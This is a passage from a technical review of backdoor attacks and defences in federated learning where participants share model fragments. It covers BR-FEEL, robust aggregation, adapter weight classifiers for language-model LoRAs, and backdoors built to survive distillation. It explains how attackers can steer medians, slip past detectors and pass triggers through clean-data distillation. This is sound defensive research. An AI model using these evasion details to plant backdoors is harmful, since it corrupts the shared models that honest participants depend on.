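In the four-parameter example at the start, A sent the values 2 and 4 for the first two parameters, and B sent 1 and 5 for the second and third. Their fragments overlap only at the second parameter, where they differ by 3. If a receiver fills the blanks with zeros, the distance becomes √(2² + 3² + 5²), or about 6.2, and most of it comes from the blanks. Two fragments with no parameters in common have a cosine similarity of 0 when filled with zeros, whatever values they contain.

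The experiments in the BR-FEEL paper show how this affects a real network. Qi and colleagues had eight honest and two malicious participants share parts of a ResNet-34. Counting the senders of each part gives the following:

| Part of the network | Honest senders | Malicious senders | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial convolutional layer | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| Its normalisation layer | 2 | 0 | 0% |
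| First block | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| Second block | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Third block | 4 | 2 | 33% |
| Fourth block | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| Final layer | 2 | 1 | 33% |

If everybody had sent the whole model, the malicious share would have been 20% in every part of it. With fragments, the share is a third in block three and the final layer, and zero in two other parts of the model. Sharing fragments therefore doesn't favour the attackers everywhere, but an attack needs only some of the layers.

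Eight of the 28 pairs of honest participants have no part of the network in common, but each attacker has at least one part in common with every honest participant. If a defence counts missing layers as differences, some honest participants may look more unusual than the attackers.

A receiver could avoid the blanks by running Krum on one layer at a time. But the third block has only six senders, two of them malicious, and Krum needs seven values to tolerate two attackers. The final layer has three senders, one of them malicious, so the number of neighbours to compare is 3 − 1 − 2 = 0 and Krum produces no score. A receiver that doesn't send these layers can add its own value, which gives Krum enough values for the third block but leaves it one short for the final layer.

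The robust learning rate, a defence based on voting, has a similar problem. For each parameter, the server adds up the signs of the participants' changes, +1 for an increase and −1 for a decrease. If the absolute value of the sum is below a threshold, the server moves the parameter in the opposite direction. Wilkerson, Lama and colleagues, in *Efficient Backdoor Defense for Federated Learning with Partial Model Inspection*, used a threshold of 4 for ten participants. The sum from three senders can never reach 4, so a receiver using that threshold would reverse every change to the final layer even if all three agreed. With a threshold of 3, one attacker could force a reversal by disagreeing with the other two senders, and with a threshold of 1 the rule would never reverse anything.

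Clipping fails differently, because one limit doesn't suit fragments of different sizes. If each parameter changes by about the same amount, the update to a fragment with 100 times as many parameters as another is about ten times as long. A limit that suits the large fragment therefore lets the sender of the small one change each parameter about ten times as much.

### A median worked out by hand

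Suppose honest participants 2 to 9 have the values 1 to 8 for some parameter, in that order. The attackers can send any value. The table shows how far they can move the median if everyone sends the parameter, if it belongs to the third block, and if it belongs to the final layer.

| Senders | Honest values | Median without attackers | Medians the attackers can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 1 to 8 | 4.5 | 3.5 to 5.5 |
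| Third block: four honest, two malicious | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 3.5 | 1.5 to 5.5 |
| Final layer: two honest, one malicious | 4, 8 | 6 | 4 to 8 |

The range of values open to the attackers is twice as wide in the last two rows as in the first. In the final layer, the single attacker can set the median to any value between 4 and 8 by sending that value. These rows apply to a receiver that also sends the layer. Other receivers have one more honest value, their own.

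The median still stops crude attacks. If the attackers sent 100, the average would be about 24 with all ten participants and about 37 in the final layer, but the median would not exceed 8 in either case. A trimmed mean gives the same protection in the final layer, because removing the highest and lowest of three values leaves only the median.

The median can do worse than averaging against a more careful attack. If both attackers send 5 for a parameter in the third block, the six values are 1, 2, 5, 5, 5 and 6. Their average is 4, only 0.5 above the honest average, but their median is 5, which is 1.5 above the honest median. Attackers who send the same value from inside the honest range can control the median when the honest participants' values differ. The same attack also shifts the median when all ten participants send the parameter, but only by 0.5.

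### The defences tested against fragments

Qi and colleagues compared ordinary averaging with three of these defences. Ten participants, all connected to one another, trained for 20 rounds on data with a fairly even mix of classes. Both attackers trained every layer that either would send, so that their fragments would fit together. The researchers tested the four attacks from the companion paper, with the same share of poisoned pictures, plus Dynamic, whose trigger varies from picture to picture.

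The table gives average results over the five attacks for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs.

| Aggregation | CIFAR-10: attack success | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | GTSRB: attack success | GTSRB: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary averaging | 95.3% | 93.4% | 96.8% | 98.5% |
| Median | 94.5% | 92.9% | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| Geometric median | 99.6% | 95.3% | 99.7% | 97.7% |
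| Clipping plus noise | 8.6% | 44.4% | 11.7% | 16.1% |

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the contributions. The paper describes applying it to each parameter separately, which would make it the same as the ordinary median. Since the two rows differ, the team presumably applied it to larger groups of parameters.

The median made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 and made the backdoor slightly more successful on GTSRB. The geometric median did worse than plain averaging on both datasets. With BR-FEEL, which keeps the fragments out of the working model, the attack success rate was about 2%.

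Two of the printed numbers look like mistakes. On CIFAR-10, the clean accuracy for the geometric median is given as 99.9% under the Dynamic attack, while the other four results are all close to 94% and average 94.1%. The more important error is for MobileNet-V2, a smaller network, where the geometric median's average attack success rate is printed as 70.7%. The five individual results average 40.7%, close to the 39.4% for ordinary averaging. The geometric median therefore had almost no effect on the attack's success there, whereas the printed figure would mean that it made the attack far more successful.

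Clipping with noise seems to have stopped the backdoor mainly by ruining the model. MobileNet-V2's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 15.5%, where random guessing gives 10%, and a model that is close to guessing rarely outputs the attacker's chosen label. The paper also has the sender clip and add the noise, so a malicious sender could skip both steps. This may be why clean accuracy rose with the share of malicious participants, since fewer participants would have been adding noise. When 90% were malicious, the attack success rate approached 100%. These results provide little evidence about how well clipping would work if the receiver applied it to incoming fragments.

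### Is the lack of overlap to blame?

The overlap calculation explains why the median could fail with fragments, but not that this is why it failed here. Qi and colleagues repeated the BadNet attack with smaller and larger fragments, which also changed the number of senders per layer:

| Fragments | Senders of third block (malicious) | Senders of final layer (malicious) | Attack success, median | Attack success, geometric median |
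|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3 (1) | 3 (1) | 97.0% | 88.6% |
| Medium | 6 (2) | 3 (1) | 99.9% | 100% |
| Large | 8 (2) | 9 (1) | 99.99% | 100% |

Thin overlap doesn't seem to be the main cause, because the median still let nearly every attack through when fragments were large. In that case, only one of the nine senders of the final layer and two of the eight senders of the third block were attackers. The paper's explanation is that larger fragments also give the attackers more parameters in which to embed the backdoor. Another possible reason is that the attackers' values were not unusual enough for a median to exclude them, as in the example where both sent 5. No run had everyone send the whole model, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

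Other research shows that comparisons often fail on whole models too. Wilkerson and colleagues tested Multi-Krum with ten participants, one of them malicious, who all sent complete updates:

| Dataset and network | Attack success, averaging | Attack success, Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet-style | 91.0% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 43.2% | 47.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-style | 100% | 99.5% |

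Multi-Krum did much better when four attackers among 40 participants each used a quarter of the trigger, reducing the attack's success rate from 66% to 5%. Its usefulness therefore depends on the attack, even when it has all the parameters it needs. *Identifying Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Anomaly Detection* (Mi, Sun and colleagues, 2022) also lists Krum and the median as ineffective against three kinds of backdoor in whole models. It cites Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who had shown that attackers can get past such rules by disguising their updates.

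Sharing fragments therefore gives less data to defences that were already unreliable against backdoors. It is still unknown how much protection is lost, because none of these studies tested the same attack and defence with both whole models and fragments.

### Defences that nobody tried

Qi and colleagues ruled out most other defences by argument. They judged that methods for filtering contributions before averaging, such as Krum, AFA, Auror and FoolsGold, would not work when only fragments are shared and there is no server. They said the same of methods that repair a model afterwards, such as pruning suspicious neurons or training the model to unlearn the backdoor. They also didn't test the trimmed mean or the robust learning rate, though they describe both as ways to make averaging safer.

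The argument is convincing for Krum and similar filters because each layer has so few senders. It is weaker for pruning and unlearning. These need a complete model but not necessarily a server, so a receiver could try to repair its own assembled model with its clean data. Repair might still fail, as two older tools often did against the PFedBA attack, but this would need to be tested.

### Looking at part of a complete update

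Some defences deliberately examine only part of each update, but this does not mean they can work when participants share only fragments. In ARIBA, for example, the server receives every participant's complete update and chooses which part to examine, although Mi and colleagues use the word "fragments" in describing the method.

The server calculates how much each participant changed the model and subtracts the average change. It then picks one convolutional layer and divides it into kernels, small grids of weights that each detect a local pattern. To find unusual kernels, it measures each kernel's Mahalanobis distance from the average kernel. This distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where kernels normally vary little. The server counts each participant's unusual kernels and removes the participants with the most. This is outlier detection rather than true clustering, although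 honest and malicious kernels did form visible groups.

In tests with 50 participants, five of them malicious, the server removed ten each time, including all five malicious ones. The attack success rate fell from 83% to 0% for a pixel pattern, from 90% to 13% for a fixed set of mislabelled images, and from 67% to 23% for a naturally occurring trigger. Each rate is based on only 30 images.

The attackers had multiplied their changes by ten to survive the averaging, which probably made them easier to spot. With less enlargement, ARIBA sometimes missed attackers, but their backdoors were also less successful. That trade-off is less reassuring with fragments, because an attacker who is one of three senders already supplies a third of the average and has less need to enlarge its changes. The server also removes twice as many participants as there are attackers, which would leave only one of those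 three senders.

Wilkerson and colleagues examine even less. Their server checks only the final layer's biases, the constants added to each class's score, which make up ten of the more than 537,000 numbers in their CIFAR-10 network. For each participant, it calculates the smallest and largest change in these biases, their spread and how lopsided they are, and rejects participants whose figures look unusual. The server could inspect every parameter, but checking only these biases saves time and exposes less of the participants' private information.

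With one attacker among ten participants, this reduced the attack success rate to between 1% and 12%, depending on the dataset and network. It also lowered accuracy, for example from 80% to 74% on CIFAR-10 with the AlexNet-style network. One reason may be the filter's strictness. Read literally, the published rule accepts an update only if its smallest change is above the 75th percentile, so the server would reject about three-quarters of the participants every round.

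The method was less reliable when participants' data differed. On handwritten digits from 3,383 writers, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time when 10% of participants were malicious, but 98.7% of the time when 30% were. At 30%, the attack also succeeded 99.9% of the time against the robust learning rate alone, but only 1.5% of the time against the two defences together.

The receiver can't inspect the final layer if nobody sends it. In the BR-FEEL layout, only three of ten participants send it, and in systems that keep the classifier private, none do.

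### When the defender has only a part

*FedRACE* (Yan, Yang and Du, 2025) studies systems in which participants share a large pretrained network, keep it frozen, and train only a small "task head" on top of it, so the server receives only a small part of each model. The server measures how far each participant's predictions for each class deviate from the values expected under a statistical model, and uses repeated random votes to decide more reliably which participants are malicious. This method detected up to 99.3% of malicious participants while wrongly flagging fewer than 1.2% of honest ones.

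These are best-case figures, and they depend on something that most fragments lack: the server knows the frozen network that produces the head's inputs.

Horus, a defence for participants with entirely different types of network, is closer to the fragment problem. In *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) had participants keep their main networks private and send the server only low-rank adapters for the first and last layers. The server receives both matrices of each adapter but uses only one, A, to judge participants.

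Because the networks differ, their A matrices have different shapes, so the server can't compare them position by position. Instead, it compares their singular values, which exist for a matrix of any shape and measure how strongly it acts in each of its main directions. The server calculates how evenly this strength is spread over the directions and how much of it is in the five strongest. It then flags participants that are far from the average on these measures.

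Horus had the highest accuracy in 49 of 54 tests. Under one attack on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 48.4%, compared with 41.1% for the median and 36.8% for Krum after padding the matrices to equal sizes. Judging participants by B instead of A reduced accuracy to 37.6%, and using both reduced it to 39.8%, because B varied so much between honest participants that the server rejected too many of them.

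The Horus tests measured how well the models worked while attackers tried to damage them, but not the attack success rate for hidden triggers. A participant could also leave A as honest training produced it and make its changes in B without changing its detection score. Horus gives less weight to B matrices that point away from the general trend, but the experiments don't show whether this would stop a backdoor. The suggested cut-off flags only participants above the 95th percentile, which means at most one of ten, although two were malicious in each round.

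### Classifiers that read adapter weights

Another approach is to train a program to tell malicious weights from clean ones, much as a spam filter learns from labelled messages. This doesn't require several participants to report the same parameter in the same round, but it needs a large collection of clean and backdoored examples.

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) introduced a collection of 13,300 adapters for language models, some clean and some with backdoors. Its classifier multiplies each adapter's two matrices to get the change to the model, stacks the results for all layers and looks for patterns in them. In the main tests, it classified at least 98% of adapters correctly. The defender has the complete adapter and could also run it in the public base model, but reads the weights because that doesn't require guessing the trigger.

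Later work needed far fewer numbers. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reduced each adapter to 20 numbers based on its singular values and classified every test adapter correctly for three model families. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that simple measures of the size of the weight change separated clean from backdoored adapters perfectly, though only in one group of adapters for one small model.

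Such results are less impressive if the training and test adapters contain the same kind of backdoor. In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on one attack and tested them on others, using adapters from the PEFTGuard collection. They compared PEFTGuard with their own method, which summarises the singular values separately for each attention head, a small unit within a language model's layers. Each score below is the chance that a classifier rates a random backdoored adapter as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5.

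| Trigger in training | Trigger in test | PEFTGuard | Z-PEFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Fixed sentence | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| Fixed sentence | Rare words | 0.670 | 0.829 |
| Sentence structure | Rare words | 0.722 | 0.601 |
| Biblical style | Sentence structure | 0.986 | 0.996 |

Across the 12 combinations in which the test attack differed from the training attack, PEFTGuard averaged 0.82 and Z-PEFT 0.87. Both are well above guessing, but a receiver that used them to accept or reject adapters would make many mistakes. For three of the training attacks, the 2026 method by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues never scored above 0.64, even when tested on the same attack. The comparison may be unfair, because that method was designed to read four matrices per layer and the adapters in this collection change only two.

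These classifiers would also be harder to use in a federated system because they were trained on finished adapters, whereas participants exchange adapters that are still in training and have already been averaged several times. For image networks, a defender would need a similar collection of clean and malicious fragments for each choice of layers. The classifiers also check one adapter at a time, so they might miss two adapters that are harmful only when combined. To check the combined change, a receiver would need a classifier trained on combined adapters.

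## Learning from fragments without putting them into the working model

A receiver that can't tell good fragments from bad ones can still keep all of them out of the model it uses. BR-FEEL, a defence that Qi and colleagues published in 2024, is based on this idea. Each honest participant builds the fragments it receives into a second model, the twin model, which serves only as a teacher. The working model learns to imitate the twin's outputs on clean pictures, a technique called distillation, and never takes in values from other participants.

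Earlier defences also used distillation, but mainly to repair models that already had a backdoor, and most needed a server with its own validation data. BR-FEEL is designed to keep backdoors out of the receiver's model and needs only the receiver's own clean data.

### One round of BR-FEEL

A round begins with training. The participant trains its complete working model on its own pictures to minimise

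loss = (1 − γ) · (label loss) + γ · (distance from the twin's outputs)

The label loss measures how far the model's answers are from the correct labels. The second term measures how far its outputs are from the twin's, usually with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the twin influences training.

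The twin gives a probability for every class, which tells the working model more than a label does. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how much of this extra information is visible. If zᵢ is the twin's raw score for class i, the probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

If the twin gives a photograph raw scores of 5 for truck, 3 for car and 0 for frog, the probabilities at T = 1 are about 88%, 12% and 1%. At T = 5 they are about 49%, 33% and 18%, so the resemblance between the truck and a car counts for much more in training.

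After training, the participant applies its mask to the working model and sends the resulting fragment, so an honest participant doesn't pass on a backdoor that exists only in its twin.

Finally, the participant averages its working model with the fragments it has received, using the usual rule. It uses the result as the new twin rather than as its working model. This twin serves as the teacher for one round, until the next twin replaces it.

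The participant must hold two complete models in memory and run the twin on its training pictures. Qi and colleagues designed the method for devices with limited computing power and memory, but they don't report its running time or memory use.

### Why clean pictures should filter out a backdoor

The toy traffic-sign classifier, whose score is s + v · relu(u · t), shows why this could work. Suppose the twin has v = −1 and u = 4, while the working model has v = −1 and u = 0. A stop sign with the trigger scores 3 − 4 = −1 in the twin, which classifies it as "pass". On an ordinary stop sign, t is 0 and both models score 3, so training the working model to imitate the twin there doesn't change u. The working model can still learn from the twin how to recognise ordinary features, which determine s.

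Experiments on whole models support this reasoning for ordinary triggers. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) planted four well-known backdoors in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, then distilled it into a smaller network using clean images. The attack success rate was 98–100% in the ResNet-50 and below 1% in the smaller network. *INK* (2023) also found that four older attacks mostly failed after distillation.

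BR-FEEL has a second source of protection, separate from distillation: a backdoor that relies on building up over many rounds has to start again each round. Suppose an attacker sends u = 5 every round, nobody else sends u, and the receiver starts with u = 0 and v = −1. With ordinary averaging, the receiver's u rises to 2.5 in the first round and 3.75 in the second, when the model starts to read the sign with the trigger as "pass". With BR-FEEL, the working model's u stays at 0, so each new twin averages 0 and 5 and gets 2.5, and even the twin never misreads the sign. An attacker could make up for this by sending larger values, such as 8, which would bring the twin's u to 4.

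### The main results

Qi and colleagues tested BR-FEEL with the same participants and attacks as the median and clipping defences. The table gives averages over the attacks.

| Network and dataset | Attack success: ordinary averaging | Attack success: BR-FEEL | Clean accuracy: ordinary averaging | Clean accuracy: BR-FEEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 1.8% | 93.4% | 87.7% |
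| ResNet-34, GTSRB | 96.8% | 1.5% | 98.5% | 82.2% |
| MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-10 | 39.4% | 2.3% | 72.3% | 66.4% |
| MobileNet-V2, GTSRB | 62.0% | 2.6% | 87.9% | 81.3% |

An attack success rate of 1.8% on CIFAR-10 is about what a clean model would score. A model with 87.7% accuracy gets 12.3% of pictures wrong, and if those errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each of those classes gets about 1.4% of the pictures. The 1.8% evidently excludes pictures that belong to the attackers' chosen class, or it would be much higher. These attacks therefore seem to have had almost no effect on the working models.

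The protection reduces accuracy on clean data, especially for traffic signs. The ResNet-34 misclassified 1.5% of clean signs with ordinary averaging and 17.8% with BR-FEEL. A participant facing few attackers might reasonably consider this loss worse than the risk of a backdoor.

The researchers also mapped which parts of a picture most influenced the model's answer. In a picture of a horse with a trigger in the lower right corner, an honest participant's model relied on that corner after ordinary averaging but on the horse's face with BR-FEEL. This agrees with the attack success rates but covers only one picture.

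### More attackers, other fragments and uneven data

Qi and colleagues also tested BR-FEEL on CIFAR-10 with the BadNet trigger, varying the share of malicious participants from 10% to 90%. The attack success rate stayed at or below 2%. With ordinary averaging, it approached 100% in about 80 rounds when there was one attacker and in fewer than ten rounds when there were nine. Clean accuracy was about 8 percentage points lower with BR-FEEL than with ordinary averaging.

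The size of the fragments made little difference:

| Fragments | Attack success, BR-FEEL | Clean accuracy, BR-FEEL | Clean accuracy, ordinary averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.8% | 87.4% | 92.8% |
| Medium | 1.9% | 87.8% | 93.4% |
| Large | 1.9% | 88.0% | 93.7% |

The results for uneven data are less clear. The researchers divided the pictures in four ways, from nearly identical mixes of classes to very different ones. They first write that the attack success rate was "no more than 2%" for all four, but their summary of the same tests gives a range of 2% to 7%. Clean accuracy in that summary ranges from 40% to 90%.

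Ordinary mistakes could account for the higher figure of 7%. A model with 40% accuracy gets 60% of pictures wrong, and if those errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each class receives about 6.7% of the pictures. If the 7% comes from the most uneven data, it may therefore reflect a poor model and not a backdoor. The drop in accuracy would then be the more serious problem. Ordinary averaging reached about 60% on the most uneven data, so BR-FEEL may have lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, compared with about 8 when the data were alike.

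### The missing comparison with training alone

A participant that ignored every fragment and trained only on its own clean pictures would also be safe from these attacks. BR-FEEL is useful only if it makes the model more accurate than that. Qi and colleagues compare BR-FEEL with ordinary averaging, but they don't report how accurate the participants would have been alone.

BR-FEEL's gain over training alone could be small if the networks were pretrained on other images. The paper doesn't specify the starting weights, but ordinary averaging reached nearly 95% on CIFAR-10 in about ten rounds, with only three passes through the data in each. Such fast progress suggests that the networks may have been pretrained. A ResNet-34 trained alone from random weights would probably fall well short of BR-FEEL's 87.7%, because the ten participants split 50,000 training images and had only about 5,000 each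 on average.

The test with nine attackers doesn't settle the question either. The one honest participant received all its fragments from attackers and was still about as accurate as the honest participants in the other tests. The backdoored twin may have been a good teacher on clean pictures, as Qi and colleagues argue, or the participant may have learned mostly from its own data.

The twin's scores would help to answer this, but the paper gives only those of the working models. The twin may not have been a good teacher. Ordinary averaging keeps the participants' models similar by mixing their parameters every round. BR-FEEL never mixes the working models' parameters and only trains the models to give similar outputs, so their parameters can drift apart. Averaging fragments from such models may produce a poor network, for the same reason that layers from unrelated networks don't work together.

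Without the twin's attack success rate, we also can't tell how much distillation filtered out. If the backdoor didn't work in the twin, as in the toy example where u stayed at 2.5, there was nothing to filter. A run with γ = 0 and no fragments, together with both scores for the twin, would show how much participants gain from sharing and whether their protection comes from distillation.

### Backdoors designed to survive distillation

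Some attacks, unlike those in these tests, are designed to pass through distillation. Ge and colleagues published the first, ADBA, in 2021. The attacker trains a stand-in student alongside the teacher and adjusts the backdoor until it appears in both.

Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, doubt that ADBA transfers much of a backdoor. They rebuilt the attack, whose code is not public, and applied its trigger to clean networks. On CIFAR-10, a clean ResNet-34 gave the attacker's answer 94% of the time. When they weakened the trigger until it no longer fooled clean networks, the success rate in students fell to between 7% and 19%, depending on the type of distillation. A pattern that fools clean models endangers every participant, but it is a different problem from a backdoor, and even refusing all fragments would not solve it.

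Their own attack, BackWeak, challenges BR-FEEL more directly. Clean models shown its trigger gave the attacker's answer less than 6% of the time. In the main CIFAR-10 test, a ResNet-34 teacher passed the backdoor to three smaller student networks. When the students learned by imitating the teacher's outputs, as in BR-FEEL, the backdoor succeeded 93% to 99% of the time. With two other types of distillation, the success rate ranged from 61% to nearly 100%. The students learned only from clean pictures that the attacker had never seen. Even a plain white patch worked 75% of the time in one of the students.

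The outcome depended on how the attacker had trained the teacher. If the teacher learned the backdoor quickly, its ordinary outputs gave almost no sign of it, and the backdoor's success rate was 100% in the teacher but about 4% in the student. If the teacher learned it more gradually, the backdoor also slightly changed the teacher's outputs on clean pictures, and the student learned those changes. The failure of four well-known attacks in the experiments by Lee and colleagues therefore doesn't show that distillation removes backdoors in general.

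Wang and Zhao used almost the same loss as BR-FEEL, with a weight that serves the same purpose as γ. The table shows how that weight affected the student at T = 5.

| Weight on imitating the teacher | Attack success in the student | Clean accuracy of the student |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18.5% | 90.1% |
| 0.3 | 86.1% | 90.2% |
| 0.5 | 97.4% | 89.8% |
| 0.7 | 98.7% | 88.7% |
| 0.9 | 99.5% | 88.1% |

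Temperature also affected the success rate, which was 21% at T = 1 and 96% at T = 3 with the weight at 0.5. Qi and colleagues give neither γ nor T, so readers can't tell whether their participants used safe settings. A low weight didn't reduce these students' accuracy, but each trained on half of CIFAR-10. A BR-FEEL participant has about a tenth, and a low γ could leave it with little benefit from the other participants.

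### Triggers that occur in clean data

An attacker can also choose a trigger that already occurs in ordinary pictures. In the toy classifier, suppose some clean stop signs have a faint mark that sets t to 0.2. The twin with u = 4 gives such a sign a score of 3 − 0.8 = 2.2 and still classifies it as "stop", so its accuracy doesn't drop. But a working model with the same s and v can match that score only if its u is also 4, and it would then classify a sign with the full trigger as "pass".

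Lee and colleagues showed this on ImageNet with an attack called DAR, which uses common patterns, such as the colours in one corner, as triggers. In the test where ordinary backdoors fell below 1%, the two versions of DAR succeeded 96% and 97% of the time in the student. Such a backdoor reaches the student only if the student's pictures show the link between the pattern and the attacker's answer. In a test with 50 classes, the success rate was at least 95% if the student's pictures included the attacker's chosen class and zero if they didn't. A participant whose data lack that class might escape the attack, but it can't know which class the attacker has chosen.

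Language models show the same contrast. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that existing backdoors transferred poorly through distillation on clean data, but backdoors transferred well when their triggers were made of tokens that often occur separately in the training text. The attacker often needed only partial knowledge of that text.

*Taught Well Learned Ill* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced another attack, SCAR, in which the teacher appears clean because it answers correctly even when the trigger is present, but a student distilled from it on clean data has the backdoor. Wang and Zhao dispute this interpretation too. They tested a simplified version and found that it succeeded more than half the time only with triggers that already fooled clean networks. The full version might do better, since it also simulates the student's training. If SCAR works as described, a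 receiver could test its twin, find nothing, and still end up with a backdoored working model.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Hidden behaviour can sometimes pass from a teacher model to a student model even when the training data seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. In one experiment, recounted in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a teacher model is told to be obsessed with cats and then continues sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers, which contain no reference to cats, sometimes starts to express a fondness for cats too. Cloud and colleagues found that this generally requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model.

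A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Let θ be the student's parameters and θ + δ the teacher's. If δ is small, their outputs on the training data differ by about Jδ, where J is the matrix that describes how the outputs respond to each parameter. One step of gradient descent on half the squared difference changes the student's parameters by

Δ = η JᵀJδ

where η is the step size. The product of this change with δ is η‖Jδ‖², which is never negative. The step therefore moves the student towards the teacher whenever the data reveal any difference between them, whatever the data are about.

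BR-FEEL meets this condition unusually well. The participant builds each twin from its own working model, so the twin and the working model have the same values for every parameter that nobody else sent, and similar values for many others. This holds even if the participants started from different networks.

But the calculation doesn't guarantee that a backdoor will transfer. In the toy classifier, u has no effect on a clean sign, so its entry in J is zero and u doesn't change. A teacher model's preference for cats is active while it generates numbers, whereas a backdoor is supposed to be inactive on clean inputs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to low-rank adapters. If that is right, the effect matters less for BR-FEEL, whose participants train all their weights, than for systems that exchange adapters.

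### What an attacker would still have to overcome

The attackers in BackWeak, DAR and SCAR train the whole teacher, while a participant in BR-FEEL supplies only some of the twin's values. In the main ResNet-34 experiment, the two attackers contributed two of the six or seven values in each average for the third block. They would also have to create a backdoor that survives both averaging and distillation in a twin that changes every round. These conditions make the attack harder, but no one seems to have measured by how much.

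This protection shrinks as the number of attackers grows. If nine of the ten participants were attackers and the masks stayed the same, the attackers would supply six of the seven values for the third block, which comes close to controlling the teacher. The 2% success rate in that test is reassuring only about the ordinary pixel trigger it used. If a backdoor began to enter the working models, honest participants would also start sending it to one another, which would weaken the protection against gradual build-up.

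Qi and colleagues leave further attacks on BR-FEEL to future work. As of October 2026, neither they nor anyone else seems to have tested the method since.

BR-FEEL also depends on the receiver's pictures being clean. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, 2025) showed that poisoned pictures can give a student a backdoor even when its teacher has none. A participant that collects pictures from the internet may not be able to rule out poisoning. It also can't safely make up for a shortage of pictures with synthetic ones, because *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* found that distillation on synthetic or unrelated pictures can pass on a teacher's backdoor.

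Chen and colleagues advise developers to test the student after distillation, even if the teacher has passed every check. A BR-FEEL participant can do this because its working model is complete, so the participant can run the same trigger search on that model as on a trial copy.
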